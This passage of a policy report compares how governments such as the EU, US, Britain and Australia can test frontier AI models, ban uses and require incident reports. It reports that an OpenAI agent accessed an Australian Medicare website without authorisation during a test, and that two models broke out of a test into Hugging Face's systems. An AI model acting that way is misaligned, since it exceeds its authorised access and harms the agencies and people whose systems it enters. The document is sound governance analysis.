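EU law covers this case in the most detail. If the model passes the EU's compute threshold, the law presumes that it carries systemic risk. Article 55 of the AI Act then requires its developer to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. In a statement on 31 July 2026, the European Commission included cybersecurity and loss of human control among the risks that these developers must address, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

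A developer that never checked whether its model helps novice hackers would struggle to show that it had assessed the risks. If it did check and got the result above, it would have to act on it. But Article 55 sets no threshold for how much help is too much. A dangerous ability is not itself a breach, and a company that finds, documents and fixes the problem has complied with the law.

Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 2025, a voluntary code for developers. Its safety and security chapter covers offensive hacking, including help that makes attacks much easier for unskilled people, so it applies to the novice result. Companies that sign the code agree to decide in advance which risks are unacceptable and not to proceed with a model that poses them.

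The code has less legal weight than its detail suggests. Article 55 lets developers "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate that they comply, but Schwab and colleagues point out that following the code does not discharge the duty. The Act gives a stronger benefit, a legal presumption of compliance, only to companies that follow harmonised standards, which are technical standards listed in the EU's Official Journal. No such standard exists yet for general-purpose models. A developer that has not signed the code still has all the duties in Article 55 and must show in some other way that it meets them. (The code that more than 180 organisations have signed, which appears in much of the August coverage, is a different one about labelling AI content.)

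The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus. One change removed the Commission's power to give a code "general validity" across the EU, on the grounds that codes "have limited legal effect". That power might have extended the code's influence to companies that refused to sign. The Omnibus also postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that the EU already regulates. It did not postpone enforcement of the rules for models, so a bank that uses a model to judge loan applications gets more time to comply, but the model's developer does not.

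### What the AI Office can do next

Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reports that the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission acts through its AI Office, and Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) lists the office's main powers.

| Article | Power | Use in the novice case |
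|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | Ask what the developer's own tests found about help with cyberattacks |
| 92 | Evaluate the model and obtain access to it | Repeat the test, or hire outside experts to do so |
| 93 | Request corrective measures | Ask for stronger safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| 101 | Fine the developer | Punish a breach of its duties, or a refusal to provide information or access |

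The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Losing access to the EU market would be worse for most developers.

It is less clear whether the AI Office could act in the two weeks before release. Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but Schwab and colleagues describe Articles 91 to 93 as powers to supervise models after they reach the market. The Act defines a model's provider partly as the company that places it on the market, so a developer could at least argue that the powers do not apply before release. If that argument succeeded, the AI Office could not compel the developer to do anything until the model was public.

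Staffing is another constraint. The office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). An uplift test requires recruiting and supervising dozens of volunteers, and several developers may release models in the same month. The office can buy help, and has divided its outside technical support into five contracts, each for a different systemic risk. The American evaluator METR holds the contract on loss of control. The office also takes complaints from the public, from companies that build on a model and from whistleblowers, so an employee who had seen the novice result could report it even if the developer did not.

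As of early December 2026, the AI Office does not appear to have fined a developer or restricted a model. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, had already urged it to be more active. After OpenAI confirmed in July that two of its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, he complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. Leicht considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile. Four months is too short to confirm this, because early steps, such as requests for documents, may never become public.

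Even withdrawing the model from the EU would not fully protect Europeans, since a novice elsewhere could use it to attack a hospital in Lyon. Full protection would require the developer to change the model everywhere. Schwab and colleagues cite opposing views on whether EU law can make developers do this. Christoph (2026) argues that a company can sell the same model worldwide and vary only the paperwork, though he allows that frontier models may be an exception. Iradukunda (2025) argues that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so adapting them for each market would cost more than using them everywhere. The novice case probably falls between these views. Anthropic already sells one underlying model with different cyber safeguards to different customers, so a fix for Europe alone is technically possible.

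### Washington: voluntary on paper

The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models but does not regulate them. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* counts developers' partnerships with the centre among the building blocks of a future safety regime. The centre could tell the developer about the novice result and warn other agencies, but the agreements are voluntary and do not let it hold back a release.

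President Trump's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave other agencies the leading role on cyber abilities and NIST only a consultative one. A developer may ask the government whether a model in development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test of advanced cyber abilities. The developer may then give agencies early access, and they jointly choose which trusted partners get the model next. The process does not cover similar test results about biological weapons.

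The order gives agencies no power to stop a release, and the relevant section cannot be read as authorising a mandatory licence. But the Commerce Department "effectively banned" an Anthropic model that same month, in O'Brien's words, so an American developer that had the novice result would be unwise to treat a call from the White House as optional.

Foreign officials cannot easily predict which result would lead to such a call. The benchmark is classified, and the government had not published the voluntary testing framework a month after finalising it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

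The latest federal commitments concern companies' internal controls. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, an accord with the White House that covers independent audits and controls for monitoring models. Duball describes it as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. On 3 December, officials and companies set deadlines for carrying it out. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. A board committee should also review compliance by then, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

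So from January, an auditor might see the novice result before the public gets the model. But the accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026), and none of the milestones Reuters lists would require a company to hold back a model because of an auditor's findings.

### California's Senate Bill 53 and the bills in Congress

The main American law in this area is a state law, California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new model, and notify the state of critical safety incidents. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

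The law might not cover the novice case. Its definition of catastrophic risk requires a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. It covers cyberattacks only if the model carries them out without meaningful human oversight, and a beginner who directs the model through eight steps of an attack is arguably overseeing it, even if poorly. It covers help with biological weapons even when a person is in charge. Even if the law applied, it would let the attorney general punish a developer that had ignored its own framework but would not let anyone in the state government block the model.

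In June 2026, US Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte drafted a bill that would have suspended state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By contrast, three proposals before Congress at the start of December would leave stronger state laws in place, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

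| Proposal | Who would test the model | What could follow the novice result |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous; developers would be liable for some unintended actions by their models |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The government could refuse the approval that the model would need before release |
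| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | The government could block the model, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |

Hashim and colleagues consider the MONITOR Act's licensing system a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. That description fits the events of June, although the order that established the administration's policy disclaims licensing. They also criticise the SAFE AI Act because most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect. However, the commerce secretary's emergency power to halt a model, which is the measure that would matter in the novice case, would apply almost at once. Only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties, and none of the three bills has passed.

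### Four families of evaluation duty

Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluating models, spread across sixteen of their twenty jurisdictions. Six are in binding law, and four of those require an evaluation. One of the four covers Brazilian courts' own AI, and another requires the AI Office to assess certain systems built on general-purpose models. The other two, Article 55 and a Korean article, apply to developers. As the previous section noted, the study contradicts itself on the Korean article. The most common form of evaluation is an organisation's assessment of itself, which appears in 90 of the 136 provisions.

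The researchers sort the jurisdictions into four families according to who does the testing and what happens afterwards. In the first, binding law requires the developer to test. The EU is the only clear member, but Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would join it if their pending bills passed.

In the second family, which includes Britain, Japan and Canada, a public body has the duty to evaluate models, and developers take part by agreement. If the developer had shared the model, British officials would learn of the novice result earlier than most. The AI Security Institute could then tell the developer how the volunteers got past its safeguards. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release. Companies have good reasons to fix these vulnerabilities, but if this one refused, the institute could brief ministers and publish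 a warning. Ministers could only try to persuade the company, because no British statute lets them delay the release of a general-purpose model.

The Japanese government has somewhat more leverage. Under Japan's procurement guideline, a ministry could refuse to buy a product built on this model. The developer might also treat a ministry's informal request as an order. But neither the institute nor the officials in charge of AI at each ministry can force the developer to change the model.

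Governments in the third family publish voluntary methods. Singapore and India are the clearest examples. Singapore's documents cover adversarial testing, prompt injection (hidden instructions in material a model reads) and the security of training data. A Singaporean bank could use them to check whether its chatbot would help an attacker. If the government's own testers obtained the novice result, they could publish it or write a better guideline. Singapore's framework for generative AI also proposes a baseline of required safety tests and, eventually, accreditation for testers, which would move Singapore closer to the first family.

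The fourth family relies on bodies that already had authority for other reasons, usually as buyers or licensing authorities. Schwab and colleagues put Australia and the United Arab Emirates here. Thirteen of Australia's 25 evaluation provisions come from the state of New South Wales, whose agencies must use its assessment framework. The framework includes questions about whether an AI system resists being shut down or shows signs of deception. The national institute in Canberra has no such authority, so it could only advise federal departments, which could then stop using a model. In the Emirates, the central bank's guidance is for licensed banks to arrange yearly cybersecurity reviews of outside AI suppliers.

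A safety institute that relies on other agencies' powers can address some dangers much better than others. A government buyer can require a model to behave properly in a hospital or tax office, but its contract doesn't cover a novice hacker with a private subscription. Even if every public agency in Australia or Japan stopped using the model, the hacker could still misuse it, unless the lost sales were large enough to make the developer change its safeguards.

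South Korea does not fit fully into any family. Its institute has no enforcement powers, but it could pass the result to the science ministry, which can order a developer to correct a problem or suspend a service. The ministry would first have to establish that the model meets the law's three conditions, and the law's grace period lasts until at least January 2027. The South Korean government therefore has powers that the British government lacks, but it might be unable or unwilling to use them in this case.

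| Capital | The tester's own options | Who could make the developer act |
|---|---|---|
| Brussels | Request measures, restrict the model, fine | The AI Office itself, on behalf of the Commission |
| Washington | Tell the developer and other agencies | No one under the June order; in practice, the White House and the Commerce Department |
| London | Tell the developer, brief ministers, publish | No one |
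| Tokyo | Report to government | Ministries, but only as buyers or through informal pressure |
| Seoul | Report to the science ministry | The ministry, if the model meets the law's conditions |
| Singapore | Publish results and methods | No one under its AI guidance |
| Canberra | Advise government | Agencies, but only as buyers |

Schwab and colleagues found that, of the eleven jurisdictions with an evaluation body, only the EU has one that can act on its findings. No national institute in the sample has enforcement powers, though a minister elsewhere in the same government may have some, as in Seoul. The researchers excluded defence and national security, so they may have missed emergency powers in those areas.

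They conclude that the gap outside the EU is "a gap in authority rather than in capability". The lack of authority is well supported, but the claim that capability is not lacking is doubtful, because their dataset does not cover institutes' staff or computers. Capability matters here because an institute that had never run an uplift test would gain little from the power to ban a model that fails one.

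### Whether testers should also enforce

The main argument for separating testing from enforcement is that developers will show more to a body that cannot punish them. Developers have given British testers unfinished models and versions with the safeguards off, though no law obliged them to. If the testers could also impose fines, a company's lawyers would probably review every file first and hand over only what the law required. The testers would then be less likely to discover the novice result.

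Separating testing from enforcement is also faster when both sides want to solve the problem. The testers can call the developer's engineers the day they get a result, and the engineers can start work on the safeguards that afternoon. An enforcer has to give notice, hear the company's response and write a decision that will withstand a court challenge, so a call is more useful when only two weeks remain. An institute without enforcement powers can also share an early, uncertain finding, whereas a regulator would have to wait until it was sure.

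One reason to combine the roles is that a developer that disagrees with the institute can otherwise release its model anyway. It might do so because stronger safeguards would annoy paying customers, or because a rival is about to release something similar. Voluntary cooperation is least reliable when a fix would hurt the developer's business, so that is when a government most needs authority.

Britain's lack of enforcement powers did not protect its access to models. Models were withheld in September 2026 after a request from the White House, not out of fear of British enforcement. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept working with the US government even though it had just restricted their products. This is evidence against the idea that developers stop cooperating with anyone who can hurt them, but it is weak evidence about middle powers, because an American company cannot stop cooperating with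 the US government as it could with Australia's.

In the United States, the June order has the NSA's director both set the standard for a covered model and decide which models meet it. Mingyan Liu argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that this leaves no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. She would have federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models, while agencies kept the final decision. These centres do not depend on developers for money and already have secure facilities. Adding them would take time, but Liu considers the delay manageable. Few middle powers have several laboratories of this kind.

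The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a developer's policy blueprint, leans instead toward testing by the government. It argues that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, this could be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors. It also proposes making developers liable for severe harm, with no blanket exemption, so that consequences wouldn't depend on a regulator. A victim's lawyers could then use the novice result in court, which would give a company that had seen it a strong financial reason to act before release. But courts rule after the damage is done, and a victim in Nairobi might find it hard to sue a company in California.

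The arguments for separating testing from regulation are good reasons not to turn the British or Australian institute into a regulator, but they do not justify a government in which nobody can act on a test result. Separation makes sense when the institute can pass a serious result to a body with the power to act, as the Korean institute can. Britain, Singapore and Australia have no such body. A country could fill the gap with a narrow law that let a minister or an existing regulator delay or restrict a model when a test result crossed a published threshold. The institute would keep its informal relationship with developers for results below the threshold.

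Such a law would need to specify when the institute must hand over a result, and that requirement would somewhat reduce trust in the institute. Schwab and colleagues found that fewer than a quarter of current provisions on assessing risk require anyone to share the result with a named authority, and 65 percent expressly do not. Even with such a law, a middle power could enforce its decision only in its own market, which a developer might choose to leave.

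Researchers can now begin to measure how much enforcement powers reduce developers' trust in a testing body. Since August 2026, the same American developers have dealt with both the EU's AI Office, which can fine them, and a British institute that cannot. If they give the British testers earlier versions, more time and fuller answers, the case for separating testing from enforcement will be much stronger than it is now. If the AI Office gets about as much, other governments will have less reason to withhold enforcement powers from their own testing institutes.

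## Prohibited uses and the reporting of serious incidents

Besides testing models, governments can ban some practices and require companies to report incidents. Middle powers have introduced many bans, mostly on how people use AI, but far fewer reporting requirements. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website without authorisation. No Australian law appears to have required the company to tell the government, which found out almost three months later.

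### Bans on capabilities, uses and outcomes

A capability ban prohibits AI systems that can do certain things, regardless of how people use them. Ethics guidance in the United Arab Emirates, for example, rules out AI that autonomously hurts or deceives humans. A government can enforce such a ban before a system is released if testers have access to the model and an agreed test for the capability.

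A use ban prohibits particular uses of an AI system. The EU's AI Act, for example, restricts the scraping of facial images and the use of biometric data to infer people's political opinions. The same software may be legal for other purposes, so the authorities usually have to wait until someone misuses it, then detect and prove the misuse.

An outcome ban forbids a harmful result, no matter how it is produced. Britain's law on indecent images of children works roughly this way, since it covers realistic computer-made images as well as photographs. Officials can act only after the harm has occurred, so they depend on complaints, police work and incident reports.

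Schwab and colleagues counted 127 prohibitions in their twenty jurisdictions, of which 90 target uses, 24 capabilities and 13 outcomes. Legislatures are used to regulating what people and companies do, which helps explain why use bans are so common. About half of the use bans are legally binding, compared with a fifth of the capability bans, most of which come from the Emirates, Australia and India. None of the 127 sets a threshold for a capability, so a tester who found that a model sometimes deceived people could not tell whether it broke the Emirati rule on deception.

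All three kinds of prohibition are weak on detection. Of the 127 prohibitions, 56 percent include no means of detecting a breach, and over half of the rest rely on the company or agency to monitor itself. Only about eight assign detection to an identified outsider, such as the police in Taiwan or a returning officer (who runs elections) in Singapore. No government has assigned it to an AI safety institute.

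Absolute bans are the least likely to have a means of detecting violations, and 27 of 39 have none. Most of them are in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which rely on complaints, ordinary policing or bad publicity. Conditional bans are more often part of a regulatory system that already has inspectors. Relying on complaints is reasonable for some crimes, such as making fake sexual images, because the victim can go to the police. But a model's hidden ability to help make a weapon has no victim until someone uses it, so banning that ability does little unless someone tests for it.

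### Why the gravest risks have the fewest bans

The sample contains one prohibition on help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and none on offensive hacking. Somewhat more prohibitions address loss of control, but nearly three-quarters of those are Emirati. In the EU, Brazil, Britain and Taiwan, all but one of the prohibitions concern manipulation, children's safety, or human rights and justice.

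Schwab and colleagues argue that governments introduced bans where they already had a suitable kind of law. Criminal codes already covered sexual images and fraud, and online safety regulators already dealt with platforms, so legislators could extend those rules to AI-generated material. They had no comparable law limiting the capabilities of general-purpose models. The study also excluded defence and national security, where some of the missing bans may be.

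The shortage is in one respect less alarming than it looks, because the study leaves out general laws that don't specifically address AI. Laws against making chemical weapons or breaking into computers apply whether or not the criminal used AI. But most countries lack a rule against releasing a model that gives criminals this kind of help. Such a rule would need a threshold and testers with access to unreleased models, and few middle powers have either.

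An international agreement could supply the threshold. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched in September 2025, asked governments to agree on verifiable prohibitions by the end of 2026. National laws give negotiators little to start from. On loss of control, the United Arab Emirates forbids certain behaviour, New South Wales asks its agencies about real-time kill switches and limits on self-replication, and India wants a human to approve critical actions. The EU's Code of Practice asks developers not to proceed with a model that poses unacceptable risks. Schwab and colleagues found that no two of these rules share a threshold or trigger.

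### The four parts of a reporting duty

Schwab and colleagues follow the OECD in defining a serious incident as an event in which AI causes death, serious harm to health, major disruption of infrastructure, a serious breach of rights or comparable damage. They divide a duty to report such incidents into four parts: who receives the report, what triggers the duty, how soon the report is due, and what happens if nobody makes it. They consider a duty that lacks any of these parts unenforceable in practice.

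| Rule | Who reports to whom | Trigger | Deadline | If nobody reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk, to the AI Office | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | Fines |
| India's cyber guidelines | Organisations under the existing cyber rule, to CERT-In, the national computer emergency team | A cyber incident, including AI-assisted exploitation | Six hours | No penalty in the guidelines |
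| Brazil's court resolution | Courts, to another public body | An adverse event involving generative AI in the judiciary | 72 hours | Corrective action |
| South Korea's financial-sector guidelines | Financial companies, to their supervisor | An AI incident that could grow into a systemic risk, or the prospect of one | "Immediately" | Nothing; the guidelines are voluntary |

The EU's rule is the only one of the four that puts a binding duty on the developer of a general-purpose model. Its weakness is that it requires reports "without undue delay" but sets no deadline. Schwab and colleagues argue that without a stated period, a developer never clearly breaks the rule. That seems too strict, because a developer that waited three months would struggle to justify the delay, though officials could hardly object to three days. Companies that signed the Code of Practice have staged deadlines. Article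 73 of the Act also sets deadlines, backed by fines, but it covers high-risk uses of AI.

India's six-hour limit for reporting incidents is the shortest in the sample. CERT-In already required organisations to report cyber incidents, and its newer guidelines list AI-assisted exploitation as one of them. Any penalty would have to come from the older rule. A model that gave dangerous medical advice would not trigger the reporting duty, however many people followed the advice, because this is not a cyber incident.

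Brazil's resolution has all four parts, which is rare. The National Council of Justice wrote it for the courts it governs, so one part of the state reports to another. The resolution may help the courts fix their own systems, but it doesn't require developers to report anything.

South Korea's guidelines have the earliest reporting trigger. A financial company should report if it is concerned that an incident may occur, so the guidelines cover near misses. No country in the sample has a binding duty to report a near miss. The EU's code defines "near miss" but largely leaves developers to judge whether one is important enough to report to the AI Office. South Korea's general AI law has no channel for reporting serious incidents, although a draft notice under it may partly provide one.

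Schwab and colleagues found only 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents across the twenty jurisdictions they studied. Ten of the jurisdictions have none of their own, including Canada, which has an institute that could receive reports. Nineteen of the 27 provisions state no consequence for failing to report. Outside the EU, no developer is currently under a binding duty to report a serious AI incident.

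India is the only country that presents its lack of a penalty as deliberate. Its 2025 guidelines propose a national database of AI incidents to which companies could report without fear of punishment, and a committee on AI in finance recommended a "tolerant, good-faith approach". Leniency can encourage reporting, since companies that expect a fine for every incident they report will report fewer. But a government can be lenient with companies that report incidents and still punish those that hide them.

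### Reporting through an existing supervisor

Countries without a general AI law often send incident reports through an existing regulator, such as a financial supervisor, a cyber agency or a privacy authority. AI rules in general often rely on existing regulators too. About a quarter of the documents that Schwab and colleagues mapped govern a single sector, and they contain about a quarter of all provisions.

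The main advantage of working through a financial supervisor is speed, because it already knows which firms it oversees, has staff who talk to them regularly and can use its existing powers without waiting for parliament. None of the five financial documents in the sample is a statute, but 15 of their 21 provisions come from bodies with enforcement powers. South Korea's guidelines may therefore have more effect than the word "voluntary" suggests.

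Established supervisors also have better methods. Some financial rules require firms to look for common causes behind separate incidents and to decide in advance how much disruption they can tolerate. Schwab and colleagues found neither requirement in any of the AI documents.

A country that relies on the older rules loses coverage. Suppose a bank's chatbot gives thousands of customers the same bad advice about their debts. If no personal data leaks, no service goes down and no transaction looks suspicious, the bank may not have to report it. If the bank does report it, the supervisor can tell the bank to stop using the chatbot but usually has no authority over the company that trained the model. The few sectoral provisions that concern a developer's own model are all unenforceable.

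The reports also go to different regulators. If the same model fails in a bank, a hospital and a court, each may tell its own regulator, and no official sees all three cases. Schwab and colleagues found no body in the sample responsible for combining these reports. Even the EU receives them separately from each developer.

Supervisors can fix part of the problem themselves. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority told firms to report suspicions that arise from the use of generative AI or deepfakes. Firms file these reports through the existing channel, but they know that AI cases count, and officials can find those cases later. A Chilean expert favoured sectoral authorities because they keep up with technology better than a legislature, but accepted that this route is less democratic. A supervisor can also withdraw guidance more easily than parliament can repeal a law. Such guidance is a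 good first step for a country with no AI statute, but it leaves AI developers with no duty to report.

### The OpenAI agent and the Australian government website

During an internal OpenAI test in June 2026, an agent that had to find figures on Australia's spending on medicines accessed the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service without authorisation. Services Australia, the agency that administers the country's universal health insurance, runs the service. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its models had accessed Australian government websites "in ways they were not authorised to" and apologised.

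OpenAI's agents accessed Australian government websites without authorization on 18 June, and the company says it discovered this on 11 August, according to Stone (2026) in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*. It told the government 30 days later, around 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public about two weeks after that. He said there had been no "broader compromises" of the country's network but called the incident "obviously unacceptable", as Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*.

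The immediate harm seems to have been small. The government found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Smalley and Greig describe the site as a portal containing private information, while Stone describes it as a statistics service separate from the system that holds health records.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) described the hack as the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The word "known" matters because OpenAI and Anthropic later disclosed comparable incidents outside Australia.

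### Whether anyone had to report it

Australia had no AI-specific regulation, only separate laws on privacy, critical infrastructure, consumer protection and data security, according to Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026*. Schwab and colleagues found two Australian provisions on reporting serious AI incidents. The provision for developers is guidance that asks them to have reporting procedures but doesn't specify when to use them.

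The other reporting duties fit this case badly. Australian law requires certain businesses to report ransomware payments, but nobody demanded a ransom. A duty to report a data breach generally falls on the organisation that held the data, which here was the victim. Such duties depend on the victim noticing the breach. Here OpenAI had the information, and nothing suggests that Services Australia knew about the intrusion before the company told it.

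Unauthorised access to a computer can also be a crime. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, by the law firm Sparke Helmore, examines how criminal and privacy law might apply to AI. But a criminal ban does not by itself require an intruder to report the intrusion. It is also unclear how a law written for human hackers would treat a company whose software did something its staff did not intend.

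So OpenAI probably had no legal duty in Australia to report the incident, though a court or regulator could disagree. None of the four rules in the table would clearly have required OpenAI to report it. The Brazilian and South Korean rules cover courts and financial companies. India's rule would have covered this kind of intrusion, but it would most naturally have applied to the agency whose website the AI agent entered.

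The EU's rule comes closest because it applies to developers, but an intrusion that exposed no patient records and disrupted no essential service might not count as a serious incident under it. A report to the AI Office in Brussels also might not have reached Canberra. The World Internet Conference lists cross-border exchange of risk information among the most evident gaps in countries' responses to AI incidents.

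### What the Australian government did next

The government commissioned a rapid review in September. According to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*, OpenAI promised money for cyber defences and a local response task force, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament in early October. The company told the inquiry that its first responses "fell short" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026).

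The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, published by the prime minister's department (PM&C), found the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure "inadequate", although the company had been constructive since then. It also found that officials had good procedures for malicious cyber-attacks but not for an incident like this one, and that uncertainty about how new it was kept them from considering the wider policy questions early on. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that also point to delays in Canberra. A faster report from OpenAI would therefore have helped only if officials had known how to respond to it.

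The review made 18 recommendations, and on 10 November Albanese said the government had accepted them all. But the review recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting duties, so accepting the recommendation does not create any. The duties would cover cyber incidents caused by agents and misaligned behaviour (when an AI system acts against its developer's intentions).

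The same day, Albanese went further and announced legislation for frontier AI companies operating in Australia. The companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls during development and deployment, and quickly notify the government of incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). A new regulator could impose significant penalties. The plan also includes risk assessments and regular disclosure of companies' safety frameworks, according to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*.

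If parliament passes such a law, Australia will have a binding duty on developers and a body that can act on test results. It is fairly clear that companies would report to the government and face penalties if they failed to comply. Legislators still have to set a deadline, because the plan says only "rapidly", and define an incident. If they copied the OECD's threshold for serious harm, the new law might not cover the event that prompted it. A lower threshold that included unauthorised access during a test would cover that event but would also bring in many minor reports.

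A reporting deadline would also have solved only part of the problem. The government learned of the intrusion about 84 days after it happened, and OpenAI itself did not know for the first 54. If the company had been required to report the access within 72 hours of discovering it, the government would still have waited 57 days. To shorten the delay further, companies would have to monitor their own agents closely, including during internal tests. The planned security controls could require this monitoring.

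The law would also apply only to companies operating in Australia. The agent got into the Medicare website during an internal test, not through a product that an Australian had bought. Another developer's agent could do the same even if the developer had no office, customers or assets in the country, and the regulator would have little means of making the developer report the incident.

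## Whether a middle power gains from its own AI safety institutions

The Australian government is planning binding rules for frontier developers, on the assumption that a country without such a company can still set terms for those that operate there. Anton Leicht thinks such attempts rarely succeed, and that middle powers have better uses for their influence and their few AI experts. He is criticizing AI safety advocates (funders, researchers and campaigners who worry about catastrophic risks), not testing institutes. But if he is right, a government cannot justify an institute by saying that it will change how American companies build their models.

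### Leicht's argument

Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Companies in the United States and China develop frontier AI, so a middle power can influence its development only from outside.
2. The US government will not let other countries decide how American companies develop AI, and a developer that finds a foreign rule too burdensome can ask Washington for help.
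3. The EU's AI Act is the leading attempt to influence developers from outside. Such attempts get harder each time, because governments now watch for them.
4. Continuing to try has costs. Americans come to see AI safety as foreign interference, and people at home see safety advocates as willing to trade away the national interest.
5. Safety advocates in these countries should therefore help their governments deal with the effects of AI instead.

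He wants more spending on defences, including new technology that protects against AI-assisted attacks, because criminals may target rich countries whose governments have paid less attention to AI. He also worries that AI could move income from a country's workers to American companies, which the US government can tax and a middle power cannot. He thinks governments that feel threatened enough might start conflicts, or try to halt AI development by cutting off semiconductor supplies.

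### Leverage over American companies

The first step is true by definition, but a country without a developer can still have leverage. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, points out that the American technology industry depends on lithography machines, memory chips and materials from Europe, Japan and South Korea. Leicht calls using this dependence as a threat "economically suicidal", and Brookings expects it to provoke the confrontation these countries want to avoid. Kenya and Nigeria don't have this leverage because they supply nothing comparable.

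Events since the summer mostly support Leicht's view of Washington. The British institute lost early access to new models after a request from the White House, and regained it only when the White House changed its mind. But the US government's wishes have changed since Leicht wrote his essay. Developers have since promised the White House outside audits, and members of Congress have drafted bills that would let the government block dangerous models. A foreign government that asks for test results may now be asking for something Washington also wants companies to produce.

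Companies also comply with some foreign demands when Washington does not stop them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99* notes that US companies already cooperate with EU enforcement on data portability and interoperability, and OpenAI answered an Australian inquiry's questions about an intrusion it probably had no duty to report. These were fairly small concessions. A large fine or an order to withdraw a model would test Leicht's claim much better, but the EU's AI Office does not appear to have issued either.

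### The foreign reach of EU law

*Brussels effect or experimentalism* credits the legal scholar Anu Bradford with developing the idea of the "Brussels effect", in which demanding EU product standards raise standards in other markets. Other governments may copy the law (the de jure effect), or companies may follow it everywhere because a single version of their product is cheaper (the de facto effect).

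Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) tentatively forecast both effects for parts of the AI Act. They thought large American companies were especially likely to apply the rules for high-risk systems worldwide. The EU has since postponed those rules, so nobody can check that part of the forecast yet. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact but a limited Brussels effect* was more doubtful at the time.

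The doubters have been closer to right about whether other countries would copy the EU's AI Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* describes Peru as the exception, with two AI laws that resemble the European one, and identifies only Canada and Brazil as drafting similar frameworks. Canada's bill has since lapsed, and Brazil's has not yet passed. Chile also has a bill modelled on the Act, but the government no longer supports it. Switzerland has not copied the Act. An expert reviewer told Schwab and colleagues that the country has so few rules of its own because it counts on EU law to cover companies that also serve the Swiss market.

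Whether that is a safe assumption depends on the de facto effect, which is disputed. In an April 2026 essay, which Schwab and colleagues summarise, Joel Christoph argues that companies can sell one model worldwide and vary only the paperwork. He bases this on a comparison with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. To comply with the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that store data and record users' consent, and after paying for that they had no reason to keep a weaker system for other countries. He says complying with the AI Act mostly means adding documents to a model the company has already built, so keeping two standards is cheap. He accepts that frontier models may be an exception, but thinks EU requirements would have influence there only if the details came early enough.

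Schwab and colleagues also summarise Iradukunda, who expects companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice to follow it worldwide, because its safety measures apply to the model itself.

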